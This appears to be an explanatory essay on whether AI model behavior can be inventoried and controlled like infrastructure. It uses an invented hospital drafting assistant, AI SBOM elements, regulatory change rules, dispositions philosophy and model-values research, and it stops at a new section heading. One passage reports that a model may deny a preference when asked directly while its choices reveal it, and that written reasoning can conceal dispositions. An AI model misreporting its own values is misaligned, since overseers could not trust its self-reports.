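# Can an AI model's behavior be treated as a controllable asset, like infrastructure?

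## What treating behavior as an asset assumes

Asset management means tracking the things an organization depends on, deciding who is responsible for each, and controlling how they change. Companies do this for buildings and machines, and their IT departments do it for servers, software and data. Standards bodies and professional associations now recommend the same treatment for AI models. But organizations mostly want a model for its behavior, which includes the replies it writes, the requests it refuses, and the steps it takes when it has tools. The asset view is that an organization can list, own, keep stable and set this behavior as it would a server or dataset, which is a bigger claim than saying it can track the file that holds the model.

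A hospital's IT department might enter two systems in the same asset register because both handle patient data. One is a records database that holds diagnoses, prescriptions and appointments and runs on the hospital's own machines. The other is an assistant that drafts replies to messages patients send through the hospital's website. A nurse or doctor reads and edits each draft before sending it. The hospital built the assistant on a language model, a program that produces text. The provider, the company that built the model, runs it on its own computers and charges the hospital for use. The hospital is the deployer, the organization that puts the model to work.

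The hospital is invented, but many real hospitals have tried such assistants. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of language models that draft replies to patients. The live trials ran mainly in the message inbox of Epic, a widely used records system, and often used GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, with the institution's own adjustments. Clinicians used the drafts sparingly and nearly always edited them. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University Medical Center in Groningen, explored what happens when a hospital introduces such drafts.

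The shared register is realistic too. The US Department of Health and Human Services has proposed new security rules under HIPAA, the country's health privacy law. The proposal, published in the Federal Register as *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), defines a "technology asset" as any component of an electronic information system, including hardware, software, electronic media, information and data. The department would expect a hospital to list AI software that handles electronic patient data in a written inventory of these assets, and to use the inventory in its risk analysis. The proposal is not yet law, and the department has moved its target for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027, according to *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), a notice from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The EHR Association's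 *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) shows that makers of health record software were still arguing over the wording in November.

### The routine for infrastructure

The IT department knows what it commits to when it lists the hospital's database in the register. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, advises organizations to start with their essential services, identify the assets that support them, work out which parts of those assets will change, and set a baseline for each part. A baseline is a recorded, approved state against which people compare later changes. For the database, it would include the software version, the configuration file, the list of accounts with access, and the fact that encryption is on. The register entry also includes a unique name for the system and an owner who is responsible for it.

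Suppose the vendor releases a new version. An engineer proposes the upgrade, a colleague reviews it for security problems, the team tries it on a copy of the database, and the owner approves it before anyone touches the live system. This sequence follows the *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management* from the US standards institute NIST (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2019), which the Missouri Office of Administration has condensed for its staff. The approved new state becomes the baseline, and monitoring compares the running system with it to catch wrong settings and unauthorized changes.

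If the upgrade breaks the appointments screen, the team restores the old version. This is called rollback, and it works only if somebody kept that version. NIST's catalogue of security controls calls for organizations to keep a set number of earlier baselines for this purpose. SPARTA, a guide to spacecraft security, calls for keeping at least two previous versions of all the spacecraft's software on the ground, because nobody can take a backup to a satellite in orbit. Rollback works for the hospital's database because the team has saved everything that determines what the database does. If the software, configuration and data are the same, the same query returns the same records.

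The usual definition of an asset is an "item, thing or entity that has potential or actual value to an organization", from ISO's *Asset management* (2024), the vocabulary standard also known as ISO 55000. According to a note, assets can be physical or non-physical, and ISO's examples of objects range from pumps and bridges to copyright and software. The definition requires only value, whereas accountants also consider who controls the thing. An assistant that saves a hospital's nurses an hour a day would qualify, and so, arguably, would its behavior by itself. But the hospital can't conclude from this that its asset-management routine will work for behavior, and ISO expressly leaves out technical guidance on managing particular types of asset.

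Practitioners have applied the routine to models anyway. A 2026 article from ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, carries over nearly all of it. The article says the register should give each model's name, owner and business use, where it runs, what data it touches, which systems it can call, which version is live, who can change it and who can roll it back. Staff should compute a hash of each model file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and refuse to deploy a file that fails the check. They should also review high-impact changes, watch for odd behavior such as sudden shifts in how often the model refuses requests, and hold timed rollback drills. The article includes in the "chain of trust" anything that "can change the output," such as prompts, the document indexes the system searches, the data used for further training, and the surrounding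 code.

The European standards body ETSI has adopted much of this routine, but it requires developers and operators to inventory their models and only recommends that they monitor the models' behavior. In its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Developers and operators "shall" keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them, and "shall" have tools for version control. Operators "should" be able to restore a known good state, developers "should" log changes to prompts and configuration, and both "should" watch for sudden or gradual changes in behavior that could affect security.

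The hospital's register might end up like this:

| | Records database | Patient-message assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of clinical systems | Head of patient services |
| Runs on | Hospital's servers | Provider's servers |
| Version | Software release and configuration file | Provider's dated model name |
| Data it touches | All patient records | Patient messages and recent notes |
| Who may change it | Database team, after approval | Digital team, after approval |
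| Way back | Previous release and nightly backup | Previous dated model name |

The dated model name in the right-hand column is a pinned version, which the provider offers as unchanging so that a customer who asks for it in June gets the same model as in March.

### Where a model's behavior comes from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the draft is finished. Running this process twice on the same patient message may therefore produce two different drafts.

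The probabilities depend on three things. The first is the model's weights, which are the numbers, often many billions of them, that it learned in training. A computer shows the model examples and adjusts the weights bit by bit to reduce its errors. After that, the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. The hospital might supply a thousand replies its best nurses wrote, and the training would adjust the weights until the model's drafts resembled them more closely. The result is a new set of weights and, strictly speaking, a new model, even if everybody keeps using the old name.

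Settings are everything about how a model runs apart from its weights and its input. They include the software that serves it, whether it reasons at length before it answers, and how the software picks each token. One common setting for picking tokens is temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model gives three candidate words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At another temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 therefore changes the probabilities to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 without changing the weights.

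The context is everything the model is given when it writes a reply. For the assistant, this means the patient's message, any earlier messages, the notes the system pulls from the record, and the system prompt, which contains the hospital's standing instructions ("be brief, be kind, never diagnose"). If the assistant can use tools, such as a search of the appointments calendar, the context also includes descriptions of the tools and the results they return. The context changes with every message. It is also the easiest of the three for the hospital to alter, since anyone with access can rewrite the system prompt in a minute without retraining the model.

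Put together, behavior is a conditional probability:

p(y | w, s, c)

This is the probability of output y, given weights w, settings s and context c. The output can be a whole draft or an action such as a calendar search. The probability of a draft is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens added to the context. A single draft is one sample from this distribution, so one good draft shows that such drafts are possible but gives little evidence of how often they occur.

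People usually use "a model's behavior" to mean a disposition, or a tendency to act in a certain way across a stated range of contexts. The hospital might care how often drafts advise a patient to change a dose. That rate is the probability of such advice for each kind of message, multiplied by that kind's share of the inbox and added up across all kinds. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the advice appears in 0.1 percent of drafts about appointments and 2 percent of drafts about medication. If nine messages in ten concern appointments, the overall rate is 0.29 percent. If the inbox splits evenly, the rate is 1.05 percent, even though the model's weights, settings and instructions are the same. So anyone who writes "rarely advises on doses" in a register has to specify the mix of messages.

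The assistant's column in the register covers little of the formula. The dated model name represents w, but only indirectly, because the hospital has never seen the weights and relies on the provider to attach the name to the same ones each time. Nothing in the column represents s or c. Most registers record about this much, although the advice from ISACA and ETSI leaves room for more. The database's column, by contrast, lets the hospital find nearly everything that determines what the database will do.

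Eric Chiu, a specialist in IT asset management who also does AI safety research, described the same gap in a talk to asset managers. In *AI Asset Management*, Chiu (2026) argued that AI systems clearly count as assets under ISO's definition, but that the profession currently manages only the "container", meaning the subscription, licence or file, and not the content, in which Chiu includes behavior. Managers of ordinary software ask whether the product is supported, patched and due for renewal, but Chiu argued that managers of an AI system have to ask whether the deployed system still behaves as it did when the organization evaluated and approved it.

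### The asset view in eight premises

There are good reasons to want the routine to cover behavior. First, it would give the hospital someone to hold accountable. If a draft tells a patient to double a dose and a nurse lets it through, the family will want to know who approved that version of the assistant, and the hospital could answer from a register that lists a real owner. ISACA's writer insists that approval come from a named person rather than a shared mailbox. The same writer thinks most organizations couldn't say how many models they have running without calling three teams and opening five spreadsheets.

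Rollback would be worth having as well. In a 2026 ISACA poll of more than 3,400 people who work in fields such as security and audit, 56 percent did not know how fast they could shut down AI after a security incident. A hospital that has practiced going back to last month's assistant is much better prepared. Auditors can also inspect baselines and change logs. *ISO 55000:2024*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute, lists managed risk, better decisions and demonstrated compliance among the benefits of asset management. A hospital would want all three for a system that writes to patients.

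The view also has precedents. Chiu points out that asset managers began with boxed software and barcode scans, moved on to licences, and then had to work out how to handle cloud services, which customers use without holding a copy. They extended their methods each time, and Chiu would like them to do so again for AI. On this argument, a model that a hospital rents over the internet is another unusual kind of asset.

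For the routine to work for behavior as it does for the database, the eight premises below have to hold. They are a reconstruction of what the asset view, in its full form, assumes about behavior. Neither Chiu nor ISACA's writer asserts all of them, and both warn that AI systems can change after release. Each premise has to hold only well enough for a register to be useful. People manage databases and servers well even though records get corrupted and servers fail.

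1. An entry can identify the behavior. The name and version in the register pick out one definite way of responding, so that two people who read the entry have the same thing in mind. In terms of the formula, whatever the entry omits from s and c either stays fixed or makes little difference.

2. The behavior is the same across contexts. Before launch, the hospital tried the assistant on a few hundred sample messages. The wording of a reply will of course vary with the message, but the dispositions the staff saw in the trial should carry over to a frightened parent at midnight and to a patient forty messages into a conversation.

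3. The behavior persists until its owner changes it. If nobody at the hospital has altered the assistant since March, the March baseline still describes it in September. Drift, a change in behavior that nobody intended, is then an occasional fault for monitoring to catch, like a failing disk.

4. A change affects only its target. Suppose the hospital has the model fine-tuned to write shorter replies, which replaces w with new weights w′. The replies get shorter, and the assistant handles questions about doses as it did before. A reviewer can therefore judge the change by looking at the part that somebody meant to alter.

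5. The organization knows the model's capabilities when it lists the model. A capability is what a model can do when people prompt and equip it well, whether or not it tends to do it. If the list is complete on the day of entry, the risk analysis that rests on it covers everything the assistant could do, including things the hospital never asks of it.

6. One party owns the behavior. For the database this is plainly the hospital. For the assistant, the provider holds the weights and the hospital writes the instructions, and the asset view needs a single party that has the authority to change what the assistant does and that answers for the results.

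7. Somebody can set the behavior to a specification. The hospital writes down what it wants, for instance that the assistant never advises a change of dose and passes all such questions to a nurse. Its staff or the provider then make the assistant behave that way, much as an administrator turns on encryption.

8. Somebody can check that the behavior complies. Tests reveal whether the assistant meets the specification, and a pass today is good evidence about the drafts it will write next week. An owner who couldn't check this would have no way to tell a good baseline from a bad one, and the auditor would be left inspecting the paperwork.

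## What an inventory of AI models records

The asset view's first premise is that a register entry can identify a model's behavior. The hospital's register records too little to offer much support for that premise, but cybersecurity agencies have specified a much fuller entry. Between August 2025 and February 2026, experts in the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group agreed on the minimum that a record of an AI system should contain, and their agencies published the list in May 2026.

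They call the record an SBOM for AI. An SBOM, or software bill of materials, lists a program's components, with the maker and version of each, in a format that other programs can read. It is most useful when someone finds a security flaw in a common component, because an organization with good lists can search them for every program that contains the component. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) urges organizations to request SBOMs for all their software, and says that AI systems may need extra elements. The G7's list is meant to supply them.

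### The G7's fifty elements

The list has fifty elements in seven clusters. The Metadata cluster covers the record itself, such as who wrote it and when. System Level Properties covers the whole AI system, including its components, how data flows between them and the intended area of use. Models has thirteen elements, and Datasets Properties has ten on the origin, content and sensitivity of the data. Infrastructure covers the software and hardware that run the system. Security Properties covers protections such as encryption and input filters, and Key Performance Indicators covers measurements.

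Seven of the thirteen Models elements help identify the exact weights: the model's name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, hash value and hash algorithm. Most of these are labels that someone attaches to the model, so they are only as reliable as that person's bookkeeping. But software computes the hash value from the file.

Only one element, the model description, can describe behavior in words. It covers the model's capabilities, its known limitations and its lineage, meaning the earlier models that developers fine-tuned or distilled to make it. (Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another.) The working group doesn't prescribe how precise the description should be, so "May give incorrect medical advice" would be acceptable, even though it is true of any language model. The description will also omit any ability that nobody has discovered yet.

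Four more elements cover the model's construction, the form of its inputs and outputs, its training and its license. These limit behavior somewhat. A text-only model won't send a patient a picture, for example, and the context length caps how much of a conversation the model can process at once. But a fine-tuned copy of a model usually has the same architecture, number of weights and context length as the original, and it can still answer a question about doses quite differently.

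No element in the Models cluster is reserved for test scores. The thirteenth element, external references, can link to a model card or system card, a document in which the developer describes a model and often publishes test results. The Key Performance Indicators cluster does have room for scores, but only in two elements, one for security metrics, such as how well the system resists manipulation, and one for operational figures, such as uptime and response time. So the hospital could fill in all fifty elements and still have no figure for how often the assistant advises a patient to change a dose.

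The working group wrote the list for cybersecurity, and its elements are voluntary. Its members considered adding an element for a system's autonomy, which would have helped to show how much damage an attacker could do by taking the system over. They left it out while acknowledging its importance, and noted that different jurisdictions might deal with autonomy in other ways, including through safety requirements. The list may also grow, since ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cybersecurity agency, says the document will probably need adapting as AI develops.

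### What a hash proves

The hash is the strongest identifier on the list. SHA-256, a common hash algorithm, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit string, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing one bit of the file flips about half the bits of the string. Nobody has publicly produced two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

Suppose the hospital ran a model on its own servers and recorded the hash of the weights file on the day of approval. If the live file has the same hash in September, the hospital can be confident that the two files are identical, and so that w in the formula p(y | w, s, c) has not changed. This rules out a swapped file, a corrupted download and an engineer copying the wrong version.

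A hash of the weights file does not cover the sampling settings or the system prompt. Somebody could raise the temperature or delete "never diagnose" from the system prompt without changing the hash.

A mismatch is hard to interpret too. The hash changes if an engineer saves the same weights in a different file format, even though the model's drafts stay the same, other things being equal. It also changes if a developer retrains the model on thousands of bad replies. The algorithm scrambles its input so thoroughly that a reviewer comparing the old and new hashes can't tell which happened, or whether the change matters to a patient.

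The hospital could also hash the system prompt, the settings and the index of documents that the assistant searches, since all of these can be stored as files. This would be consistent with ISACA's advice to track everything that can change a model's output. Only the patient's message and the material that comes with it would then vary. The inventory entry would identify one fixed rule that assigns probabilities to possible drafts for every possible message.

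This is the best case for the first premise, and it's a fairly good one. Two people who read such an entry would have the same model in mind, in the sense that two people with the same ISBN have the same book in mind, but they might not know how the model behaves. An administrator can open the records database's configuration file and read that encryption is on, but nobody can yet learn that a model avoids advising on doses by reading its weights file. They have to run the model on many messages and count how often it gives such advice.

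### The hospital's entry, filled in

The hospital doesn't run its own model, so its position is weaker than the best case. The table uses invented details to show what the hospital might write under some of the G7's elements.

| G7 element | The hospital's entry | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Provider's dated model name | Whether the same weights always answer to that name |
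| Model hash value | Unknown | Which file is running |
| Model description | "General-purpose assistant; may state false things with confidence" | How often it does so in replies to patients |
| Model properties | Transformer; number of weights unknown | How the design affects the drafts |
| Model training properties | Link to the provider's model card | Which examples shaped its medical advice |
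| System components | Model, record search, calendar search | The wording of the system prompt, unless somebody adds it |
| Infrastructure software | Hospital's own connecting software | The provider's serving software and its settings |
| Intended application area | Healthcare, replies to patients | What the assistant does with requests outside that area |
| Operational performance KPIs | Available 99.9 percent of the time; drafts in four seconds | The share of drafts that advise a change of dose |

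The hash is marked "unknown" because the working group instructs whoever fills in the record to do so if they have no access to the file. A customer who rents a model over the internet normally has no access. The provider could publish a hash, but the hospital would have no file to check it against. It would have to trust that the provider was running the file that matches the hash, just as it already trusts the provider about the dated name.

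The digital team could fill some of the gaps in an afternoon, because it knows the system prompt and any settings the provider lets it choose. None of the fifty elements is specifically for a system prompt, however. Measuring the rates in the right-hand column would take longer, because somebody would have to collect a realistic mix of messages, generate drafts and have clinicians read them.

Security controls don't fill this gap either. An overlay is a selection from NIST's general catalogue of security controls, adapted to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes a project to write a series of overlays for AI. (The project had "AI" in its name until October 2026, after a presidential order in September told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead.) NIST proposes five use cases: assistants built on language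 models, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and controls for developers. The overlay for predictive AI had reached the annotated outline stage by January 2026.

The overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. These are the traditional aims of information security, and NIST expects to pursue them with methods much like those used for other software. For the hospital, confidentiality would mean that strangers can't read patients' messages, and availability would mean that the assistant works when it is needed. Integrity would include making sure that nobody has tampered with the weights or configuration settings, both of which NIST names as components to cover. These protections are worthwhile, but if the approved model already tends to advise on doses, integrity controls will preserve that behavior too.

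### Why bank regulators left language models out

US banks have more experience than most organizations with inventories that cover behavior. In 2011 their regulators issued guidance calling for an inventory that recorded each model's purpose, its inputs, any restrictions on its use and whether it was working properly. That last item describes the model's behavior, and banks can check it for many of their models. If a credit model predicts that 3 percent of a group of borrowers will default and 6 percent do, the bank knows the model was wrong and by how much.

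The regulators replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve issued a matching letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation joined them. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't enforceable. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

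The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* suggests a further reason why they fit badly, although the regulators don't give it as one. It defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". Banks can compare these estimates with what later happens, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis. The guidance recommends doing this even for models bought from vendors who keep the code and data secret. So a bank can know quite a lot about how a model behaves without seeing the file.

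A draft reply to a patient isn't an estimate, so the hospital can't check it against a later outcome. The closest substitute is to track how nurses edit the drafts. A rising share of heavily edited drafts would be a warning, but nurses also edit for tone and length, and a tired nurse may let a bad draft through. The hospital could count instances of dose advice directly, as long as it decided beforehand what to count.

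Banks still have to manage the language models they use. Under the Federal Reserve text, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide the controls for any tool outside the guidance. The agencies also planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Such a request creates no new rules (The Daily Record, June 2026), but it gives the agencies information they can use to decide whether to act.

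The OCC then announced its own framework on November 4 in *Super Intelligence* (2026) for its examiners, who inspect banks, to use in evaluating AI. The framework applies more to generative and agentic systems than to older models, and the OCC suggests classifying them by the consequences of failure rather than technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

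The framework also describes a fuller inventory than the April guidance does, but doesn't require banks to adopt it. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, a bank may document what a system is and isn't designed to do, who can use it, which data and systems it may reach, what actions it could take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The inventory may also link those limits to the system's owner, origin, autonomy and monitoring.

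Most of these entries record what a model is permitted to do. "May not start payments" is reliable if the bank has given the agent no access to the payment system, because the agent then can't start one whatever its dispositions are. The hospital should restrict access in the same way. If the assistant has no means of sending a message, the register can state that it never sends one without a nurse. But no access setting can block a draft that recommends a higher dose while allowing one that recommends a phone call, because both are text. Unless somebody measures what the assistant actually writes, the register can record only what the hospital wants it to write.

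### When a changed model needs a new entry

An inventory entry that identifies a model should also make clear when a change has turned it into a different model. The G7's list helps a little, because a fine-tuned model can have its own version and hash, and the lineage part of its description can include the name of the model it came from. But the hospital can't tell from these details whether its approval of the original model still covers the fine-tuned one.

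A strict rule would open a new entry whenever the hash of the weights file changes. This would catch every retraining, but it would miss every change to the prompt, and the hospital would have to repeat approval when an engineer saved the same weights in a new format. Regulators have tried other rules.

In its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission uses computing power to help determine when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider in its own right, with a provider's legal duties. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. If the company can't find out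 or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of a fixed amount instead. That amount is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk and 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

The hospital would be far below the one-third threshold. The computing power used for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens processed. Fine-tuning all the weights doesn't change their number, so the hospital's share is roughly its number of tokens divided by the number in the original training. If the provider trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, and the hospital fine-tunes it in three passes over 1,000 nurses' replies of about 1,000 tokens each, including the patients' messages, the hospital uses 3 million tokens, or one five-millionth of the original number. To reach a third, it would need 5 trillion tokens, more than 1.5 million times as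 many.

The Commission's criterion, a share of computing power, is a poor guide to behavior. Small fine-tunes can have large effects, well beyond what their developers intended, and rewriting the system prompt can change behavior with no training at all. A company could also use an enormous amount of computing power to teach a model several new languages and leave its conduct in English much as it was. A hospital that used this criterion to decide when to repeat its safety checks would almost never repeat them. But the Commission needed a threshold for assigning legal duties that companies could calculate before they start work, and a share of computing power works tolerably well for that.

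The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules for medical devices come closer to addressing behavior. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022, Congress created an exception for changes described in a predetermined change control plan that the agency has authorized in advance. Under the FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI, first issued in December 2024, a plan should include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

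The maker of a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it every year on scans from more hospitals, test each new version on scans kept out of training, and release it only if it still finds at least 90 percent of strokes without raising more false alarms. Each version has new weights and a new hash, but the maker can release it without going back to the agency as long as it stays within the plan. A version that also looks for tumors would fall outside the plan and need its own review.

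In this scheme, approval carries over from one version to the next largely on the basis of measured performance. That is much closer to what a hospital cares about than a share of computing power, but it covers only what somebody chose to measure. Suppose 95 percent of the stroke cases come from a common type of scanner and 5 percent from a rare one. A new version finds 92 percent of strokes on the common type but only 70 percent on the rare type, down from 90. Its overall rate is about 91 percent, so it passes. A careful plan would set a separate threshold for the rare scanner, but the people writing it would have to think of that beforehand.

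The hospital's assistant may not count as a medical device, since it only drafts replies for a nurse to edit, but the hospital could still adopt the method. It would keep a fixed set of sample messages, set a limit on how much dose advice the drafts may contain for each kind of message, and extend an approval to a new version only if its drafts stay within those limits. A drafting assistant can fail in many more ways than a stroke detector, which has one main job, so the hospital would have to choose which failures to count. It would also have to repeat the test whenever the digital team edited the system prompt, even though that edit would change neither the provider's dated model name nor the weights.

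## How far a model's dispositions hold across contexts

A hospital that tests its assistant on a fixed set of sample messages learns how it handles those messages, but also needs to know how it will handle others. The asset view's second premise is that behavior is the same across contexts, so the tendencies staff saw in the trial should recur when a frightened parent writes at midnight. Philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to say what it is to have such a disposition, and some of the difficulties matter to anyone who has to write a register entry.

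### What it means to have a disposition

A glass can be fragile even if it never breaks, so "fragile" has to describe what the glass would do. On the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response were the stimulus to occur. A fragile glass would break if somebody struck it, and an assistant disposed to advise on doses would do so if a patient asked about medication.

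A live wire might be defined as one that would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it. In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin published a counterexample, an imaginary device called an electro-fink. One version makes a live wire go dead the instant anything touches it, so the wire wouldn't conduct if touched, even though it is live until then. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, points out that a fast circuit breaker does nearly the same thing. Lewis also imagines a sorcerer who is fond of a certain glass and will cast a protective spell the moment anything strikes it. The glass wouldn't break, but Lewis still counts it as fragile because it is an exact copy of other fragile glasses from the same production line.

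Lewis revises the definition to include the internal property that would help cause the glass to break, such as the way its molecules bond. A glass with such a property, B, is fragile if B and a strike would together cause it to break, provided it kept B for long enough. B must include everything about the glass itself that would contribute to the breaking, so a glass with only some of the properties it needs to break doesn't count. The sorcerer's glass is fragile on this definition because the spell protects it by removing B.

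A glass packed in a box of foam raises a different problem, because it keeps B when somebody hits the box but still doesn't break. Philosophers say that the foam masks the glass's disposition to break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains why Lewis's repair doesn't seem to help here, and Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, agrees and offers a reformulation. Lewis suspected that the disagreement was only about how to define the disposition. One can define a poison as something that kills if swallowed and say that an antidote masks this disposition, or define it as something that kills if swallowed without its antidote.

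For a language model, the weights correspond to B. A patient's message doesn't change them, so a model by itself can't lose a disposition the way Martin's wire does. The provider's software would act much like a fink if it switched to a different model whenever a message mentioned suicide. Masks are much more common. The instruction "never diagnose" in the system prompt is a mask, like the foam, because the same weights might produce a diagnosis without it. A filter that blocks certain drafts and the nurse who edits drafts are also masks.

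Lewis gives the example of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist whose very big brother will deal with anyone who bothers him. Lewis concludes that the dangerous disposition belongs to the brother. Similarly, if patients never receive dose advice because a nurse deletes it, the register should attribute this to the nurse. The system prompt is harder to place because it is outside the provider's model but part of the hospital's assistant. "Rarely diagnoses" could therefore be true of the assistant but false of the model, in which case a team building another tool on the same model would be wrong to copy the entry.

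This leaves open how often a fragile thing has to break. In *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, Manley and Wasserman (2008) propose that a fragile thing breaks in a suitable proportion of the cases in which somebody drops it. This explains how one glass can be more fragile than another. It also handles what they call an Achilles' heel, such as a sturdy concrete block that isn't fragile but shatters if it lands on one particular corner at exactly the right angle and force. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, considers a plate with a 99 percent chance of breaking in any given drop, and argues that the proportion should count each fully specified outcome. A model that samples its words is much like that plate, because the same prompt can produce different responses.

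The main objection to the proposal is that there are infinitely many possible drops and no obvious way to say what share of them ends in breakage. The hospital's case is easier because it can count the messages in its inbox.

### A rate over a stated mix

For a model, then, a measurable disposition is an average rate over a stated distribution of contexts, like the rate of dose advice across the hospital's inbox:

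R = Σ q(c) × P(act | w, s, c)

Here q(c) is the share of traffic from context c, and w and s are the weights and settings, as before. Someone has to decide beforehand what counts as the act and which contexts to include in the sum.

Suppose an assistant fails in 1 percent of routine requests and 20 percent of unusual ones. If unusual requests are a tenth of the traffic, the overall failure rate is 2.9 percent (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20). If they are half, the rate is 10.5 percent, even though the model hasn't changed. Each additional percentage point of unusual requests adds 0.19 points to the failure rate, so a hospital with a 5 percent limit would exceed it once unusual requests passed about 21 percent of traffic. That could happen within a month if a nearby clinic closed and its patients with the most complicated cases began using the hospital's assistant.

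The hospital should therefore record both rates as well as the average, so that staff can recalculate the average when the mix of messages changes. But this works only if the rate within each kind of message stays the same. "Unusual" messages could include those about a rare disease, those written in Somali and those from a parent writing on behalf of a teenager. If the new patients mostly write in Somali and the trial included no Somali messages, the 20 percent rate is a guess.

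An average also hides rare inputs that reliably cause failures. If a phrase always triggers dangerous advice but appears in only one message in 100,000, it adds just 0.001 percentage points to the rate of dangerous advice. Each known trigger therefore needs its own line in the register.

A model's disposition is different from a single output and from a capability. One bad draft shows only that the rate of bad drafts isn't zero. A model that can work out a child's dose correctly might hardly ever do so unless asked. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction, arguing that the danger from an AI system depends on its propensities as well as its capabilities.

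A model's answers about its own values are outputs produced in an unusual context, and they may not match its behavior elsewhere. If a hospital asks its assistant whether it gives dose advice, staff still have to count the drafts that contain such advice. Mazeika and colleagues warn that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, may deny preferring the people of one country to those of another when asked outright, even though its choices between specific outcomes imply such a preference. A model's written reasoning can also mislead, because it doesn't always reveal a disposition that further training has changed.

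### Evidence for model-wide values

The mix of contexts would matter less if a few general values governed a model's choices everywhere. Mazeika and colleagues argue that large models have something like this. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and made each model pick A or B. They asked each question ten times in most experiments, and they swapped the order of the options because some models tend to pick the same letter when they have no clear preference.

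They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. In their model, each outcome x has a utility that varies from one choice to the next, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance into a probability. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84 percent of the time. If no set of scores fits the choices well, then the preferences don't form a consistent order.

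The fit improved as models got larger. The largest models had circular preferences, such as x over y, y over z and z over x, in fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 percent of the time. The researchers also fitted a curve to the utility of different numbers of lives, and calculated from it that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

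For GPT-4o and its smaller version, the utilities representing these preferences correlated strongly across seven languages and across changes in punctuation, phrasing and option labels. They also stayed stable when the question followed long, unrelated logs from a software project. If that stability extended to ordinary work, a register could list a model's values once and the entry would apply everywhere.

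There are two reasons for caution even before the task changes. First, most of the evidence consists of answers to hypothetical questions, which the researchers class as stated preferences, and choosing between a kayak and a fall in poverty is very different from drafting a message to a patient. Second, a utility function might fit a fixed list of choices without predicting new ones.

Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by taking 100 of the original outcomes and arranging seven versions of each from least to most desirable. A model that prefers curing an illness to some alternative should also prefer curing a worse illness to that same alternative. So when the model compares each version with a fixed alternative, it should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one.

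The percentage often fell. The researchers compared every ladder with 30 alternatives, which gave 3,000 sequences of seven percentages for each model. For the small, middle and large sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the share of sequences that never fell was 25.3, 54.1 and 41.3 percent with reasoning off, and 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 percent with it on. A tiny drop at any of the six steps fails the whole sequence, so these figures don't show that most of the models' choices are incoherent. The test is also lenient in one way, because a model that ignores the changes entirely passes. The reasoning setting can matter more than size, since the smallest model with reasoning on beat the largest with it off.

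### The same choices in five writing tasks

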